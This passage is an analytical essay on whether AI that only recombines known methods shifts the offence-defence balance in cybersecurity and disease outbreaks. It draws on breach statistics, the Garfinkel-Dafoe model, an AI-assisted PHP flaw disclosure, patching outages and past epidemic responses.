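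The search could still fail for lack of useful feedback. AlphaEvolve can build on a program that runs 1 per cent faster, but a learning method with one essential part missing might do no better than a useless one. Byrnes expects the new method to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A program that kept only the highest-scoring designs would probably discard it before then.

Byrnes also replies that he is not sure it matters to him whether a person or a language model finds the method, because he is concerned about what happens afterwards. He thinks researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results are most likely to find it. A language model with no original ideas could help them find it sooner by writing their code and running their experiments.

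## Whether AI limited to known methods favours defenders

An AI without original ideas can work for defenders as well as for attackers, and there is an argument that defenders would gain more from it:

1. An AI that only recombines what people know can attack only in ways that defenders can study beforehand.
2. Defenders can therefore prepare for its attacks.
3. People can still invent new defences, which the AI would not know how to overcome.
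4. So this kind of AI shifts the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to prevent or survive the attack) towards defence.

When Liron Shapira interviewed Byrnes in February 2026, he suggested that Byrnes was not very worried about language models because humanity could always pull "a novel defense out of our bag of tricks". Byrnes did not take up the suggestion. He said it was a little reassuring that language models could not run the world alone, but that he had limited time and wanted to spend it on the superintelligence he expects later. He also praised people who work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, so he evidently doesn't think human inventiveness has dealt with those dangers.

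### Known flaws that stay open

Step 2 is doubtful because knowing about an attack does not stop it. The 2026 edition of an annual study by the American telephone company Verizon covers more than 22,000 data breaches in the year to October 2025. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of cases where the way in was known, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

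The study also looked at flaws that the American government has publicly listed because attackers are using them. The 13,000 organisations in the sample fully fixed only 26 per cent of these, down from 38 per cent, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average first attack on a flaw came 63 days after the patch in 2018, a day before it in 2024, and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. A few flaws that spies used for months before anyone noticed could pull down this average, so it does not mean that most attacks come before the patch. But the trend counts against step 1, because defenders cannot study a flaw they do not know about. Both kinds of attacker can also use the same flaw. At least two groups exploited a flaw in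 Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more did so afterwards.

Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's team for investigating break-ins, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames the vast majority on ordinary human and organisational failures. However, Verizon warns in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that attackers who use AI now need hours instead of months to exploit a known flaw. If that is right, a delay of 43 days matters more.

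Defenders have one large advantage because attackers ignore most flaws. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports a later VulnCheck count that covers all flaws. By mid-November, the firm knew of attacks on 1,363 (1.4 per cent) of the 100,000 flaws made public in 2026. A defender who could predict which flaws attackers would choose would have far less to do. But attackers presumably ignore some flaws because exploiting them is too much work, and AI reduces that work.

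### Five hundred weaknesses

Suppose an organisation has 500 places where a known attack might work, such as old programs and weak passwords. Each is open with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. An attacker who tries all 500 finds at least one open with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent.

The organisation has closed nearly every weakness, but the attacker will still almost certainly get in. If each weakness has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being open, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 39 per cent.

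Automation lets attackers try more weaknesses and lets defenders leave fewer open. The table gives the chance that the attacker finds a way in.

| Chance that each weakness is open | Attacker tries 50 | Attacker tries all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 39 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent |

If AI makes both sides ten times as thorough, the attacker's chance of success stays at 39 per cent. The attacker then has nothing left to try, while the defender can go on closing weaknesses. This supports the argument for defence if the number of weaknesses stays at 500. If AI also finds 4,500 more, and the defender leaves 0.1 per cent of the total open, the attacker's chance goes back up to 99.3 per cent.

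The assumption of independence leaves out differences between organisations. One that neglects one patch probably neglects others. Suppose that nine organisations in ten leave each weakness open with a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the tenth with a probability of 9.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the attacker can now get into only about 45 per cent of organisations instead of nearly all of them. These include all of the careless organisations and fewer than half of the careful ones.

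Organisations also use the same software, which matters more for the risk of catastrophe. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance of being vulnerable to attack on a given day. If the chances are independent, about ten hospitals are vulnerable at a time, and hardly ever more than 25. If they all depend on one program, all 1,000 are vulnerable on one day in 100 and none on the other 99. The average is the same, but only in the second case could an attacker shut them all at once.

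### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. One of their models concerns zero-days. Out of N flaws in a system, the attacker finds A and the defender finds and closes D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (1 − D/N)

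zero-days. With 100 flaws, if each side finds ten, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number is back to nine, and if each finds all 100 it is zero. More effort therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The pattern appears wherever four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops attacks there.
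- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to armies too. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend its Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, and Germany went round them in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would probably have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

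Missile defence seems to lack the second condition, because interceptors interfere with one another long before there are enough of them to stop every missile. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and the defender fires two at every missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of ten but 25 out of 100. The defender is therefore worse off when both sides build more. Step 2 fails for missiles however well people prepare, even though missiles are a known weapon that people have studied for decades.

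For software, the model offers some support for the argument, though it could not have been designed with language models in mind. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and shows that the defender gains if they overlap. An attacker's AI that knows only standard methods will tend to find flaws that a defender's AI has already found with the same methods. If both sides find the same 50 flaws out of 100, the attacker has no zero-days.

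The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but the Verizon figures suggest otherwise. The next table adds a repair rate to the formula, using Verizon's 26 per cent as an illustration.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes every flaw it finds | Usable if the defender fixes 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
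| 90 | 9 | 69 |
| 100 | 0 | 74 |

In the last column, the defender never reaches the favourable stage. With this formula, whenever defenders repair less than half of what they find, better tools on both sides always help the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence, and that many do not.

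### The rush to patch PHP

In October 2026 AI helped to turn an old weakness in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, into an emergency. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the history of one of PHP's two flaws goes back to a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers could not agree what to do about it. Some fixes might have broken older programs or required changes to many add-ons, and nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw, so work on a repair started and stalled for months.

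The security company Calif then used AI to build working exploits, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a key role in identifying the problem. The researchers told the organisation that maintains PHP before telling the public, and a patch came out on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Nine days later, Whittaker judged that mass break-ins had largely not happened.

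AI helped defenders succeed in this case, but the case also shows a risk in step 2. The developers had decided which flaws to fix based on what people could exploit at the time. A flaw that looks harmless by that standard can become dangerous when exploits become easier to develop, even if nobody discovers a new kind of attack.

Hurried patching can also disrupt the systems being patched. On 17 November a network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after the PHP alert some systems did "not come back up" when staff patched them, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The network appeared to be working again by 20 November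 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials at a congressional hearing on 18 November repeatedly blamed patching for the outages but did not say that AI had found the flaws. The officials had seen no sign of adversaries using the disruption to attack. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix from the summer and said that AI was not involved. So the NSA's is the only one of these cases with a fairly clear link to flaws that AI helped to find.

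Releasing more patches makes it more likely that one will break something. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important (an invented figure), at least one would do so in about 6 per cent of months with 60 fixes and 70 per cent of months with 1,200. Companies can test patches first, but the flaw stays open while they do. Every patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google says that hackers are using language models to work backwards from patches to the flaws they repair.

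Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI so far. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders because it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. Justin Cappos of New York University thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Both may be right, because finding flaws helps defenders only to the extent that they can be fixed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog of reports so large that some flaw-reporting programmes had to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

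### How far a head start goes

AI companies have tried to help defenders by giving them new models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start defenders need depends on how quickly they patch. If organisations close half of the remaining flaws every 43 days, 23 per cent are still open after 90 days and about 5 per cent after 180. Reaching 1 per cent, the level in the 500-weakness example, takes more than nine months. These figures are optimistic, because organisations did not fully fix most of the listed flaws in Verizon's study, so the 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws they did fix.

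The PHP case shows that a head start reaches only some defenders. The developers had about two months between the alarm in August and the release in October. Website operators did not get that much warning, and their race with attackers began when the patch came out.

The argument for defence is therefore strongest when one company can repair a flaw for everyone before attackers hear of it, for example when it runs the software on its own servers. It is also fairly strong for browsers and phones that update themselves. It is weak for hospital scanners and factory controllers, because each owner has to install the patch and may have to stop the machine to do so, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. An AI limited to known methods can go through a list of such machines and try old attacks on each.

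### Known diseases and the defences that exist

Most defences against disease take longer to deliver than a patch. Past outbreaks show how much protection people had when they needed it.

| Outbreak | What people already had | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Antibiotics that work if patients take them early | Doctors offered them to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed; five people died |
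| Influenza, 2009 | A routine way to make vaccines for new strains | The first doses arrived about six months after scientists identified the strain, shortly before American cases peaked |
| Ebola, 2014–16 | Experimental vaccines but no licensed one, 38 years after the discovery of the virus | More than 11,000 people died, most of them before a trial showed that a vaccine worked |
| Mpox, 2022 | A licensed vaccine | Doses were scarce for months, and the virus reached more than 100 countries |

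The anthrax case fits the argument well because the agent was familiar, the treatment was cheap, and the disease does not pass from person to person. With a contagious disease, delay does much more harm. If cases double every week, delivering an existing vaccine four weeks late makes the outbreak 16 times as large. Smallpox is an extreme example. The United States stores enough vaccine for its whole population, and the vaccine can protect people even a few days after infection. But routine vaccination ended decades ago, so health workers would have to find and vaccinate people within days, in many places at once.

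Unlike defenders of computers, defenders against disease do not have to protect everyone. If each patient would infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once more than two thirds of people are immune. Known agents are also easier to detect early, because DNA sellers already screen orders for them and laboratories have tests for them, though doctors must first think to order a test.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result does not settle which side would gain there if both had better AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such a broad claim. But the table shows that tested doses were the main shortage in several outbreaks, and better AI would help with that only if it sped up trials and manufacturing.

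### Defenders with the same limit

Step 3 depends on people inventing defences that an AI limited to known methods cannot overcome. The signature scheme HAWK was a new defence, but Claude found a serious weakness in it using tools that cryptographers already had. Even an original design may contain a known type of mistake.

New defences also take time to test and spread. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but nobody outside a trial received an mRNA vaccine until December. Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, has had a stable version since 2015, but most of the code in the major operating systems is still in older languages.

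If the defenders' AI has the same limit as the attackers', it cannot invent new protections either. This need not hurt the defenders, because an AI that knows only existing methods could still translate old programs into Rust, check backups and install patches, all of which would make most known attacks harder. A limit on both sides helps whichever side already has the better methods. In software that is often the defender, if someone applies them, but it may be the attacker where no good defence exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of someone using a fairly weak model to design a toxic agent for which a defender with a much stronger model might still not find a cure.

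When people misuse AI, both attackers and defenders have human inventors. If an AI acted alone, which is the situation Shapira described, only the defenders would have them. This would give defenders an advantage, but they would need time to use it, and the break-in at Hugging Face took far less time than it takes to invent, test and install a new defence.
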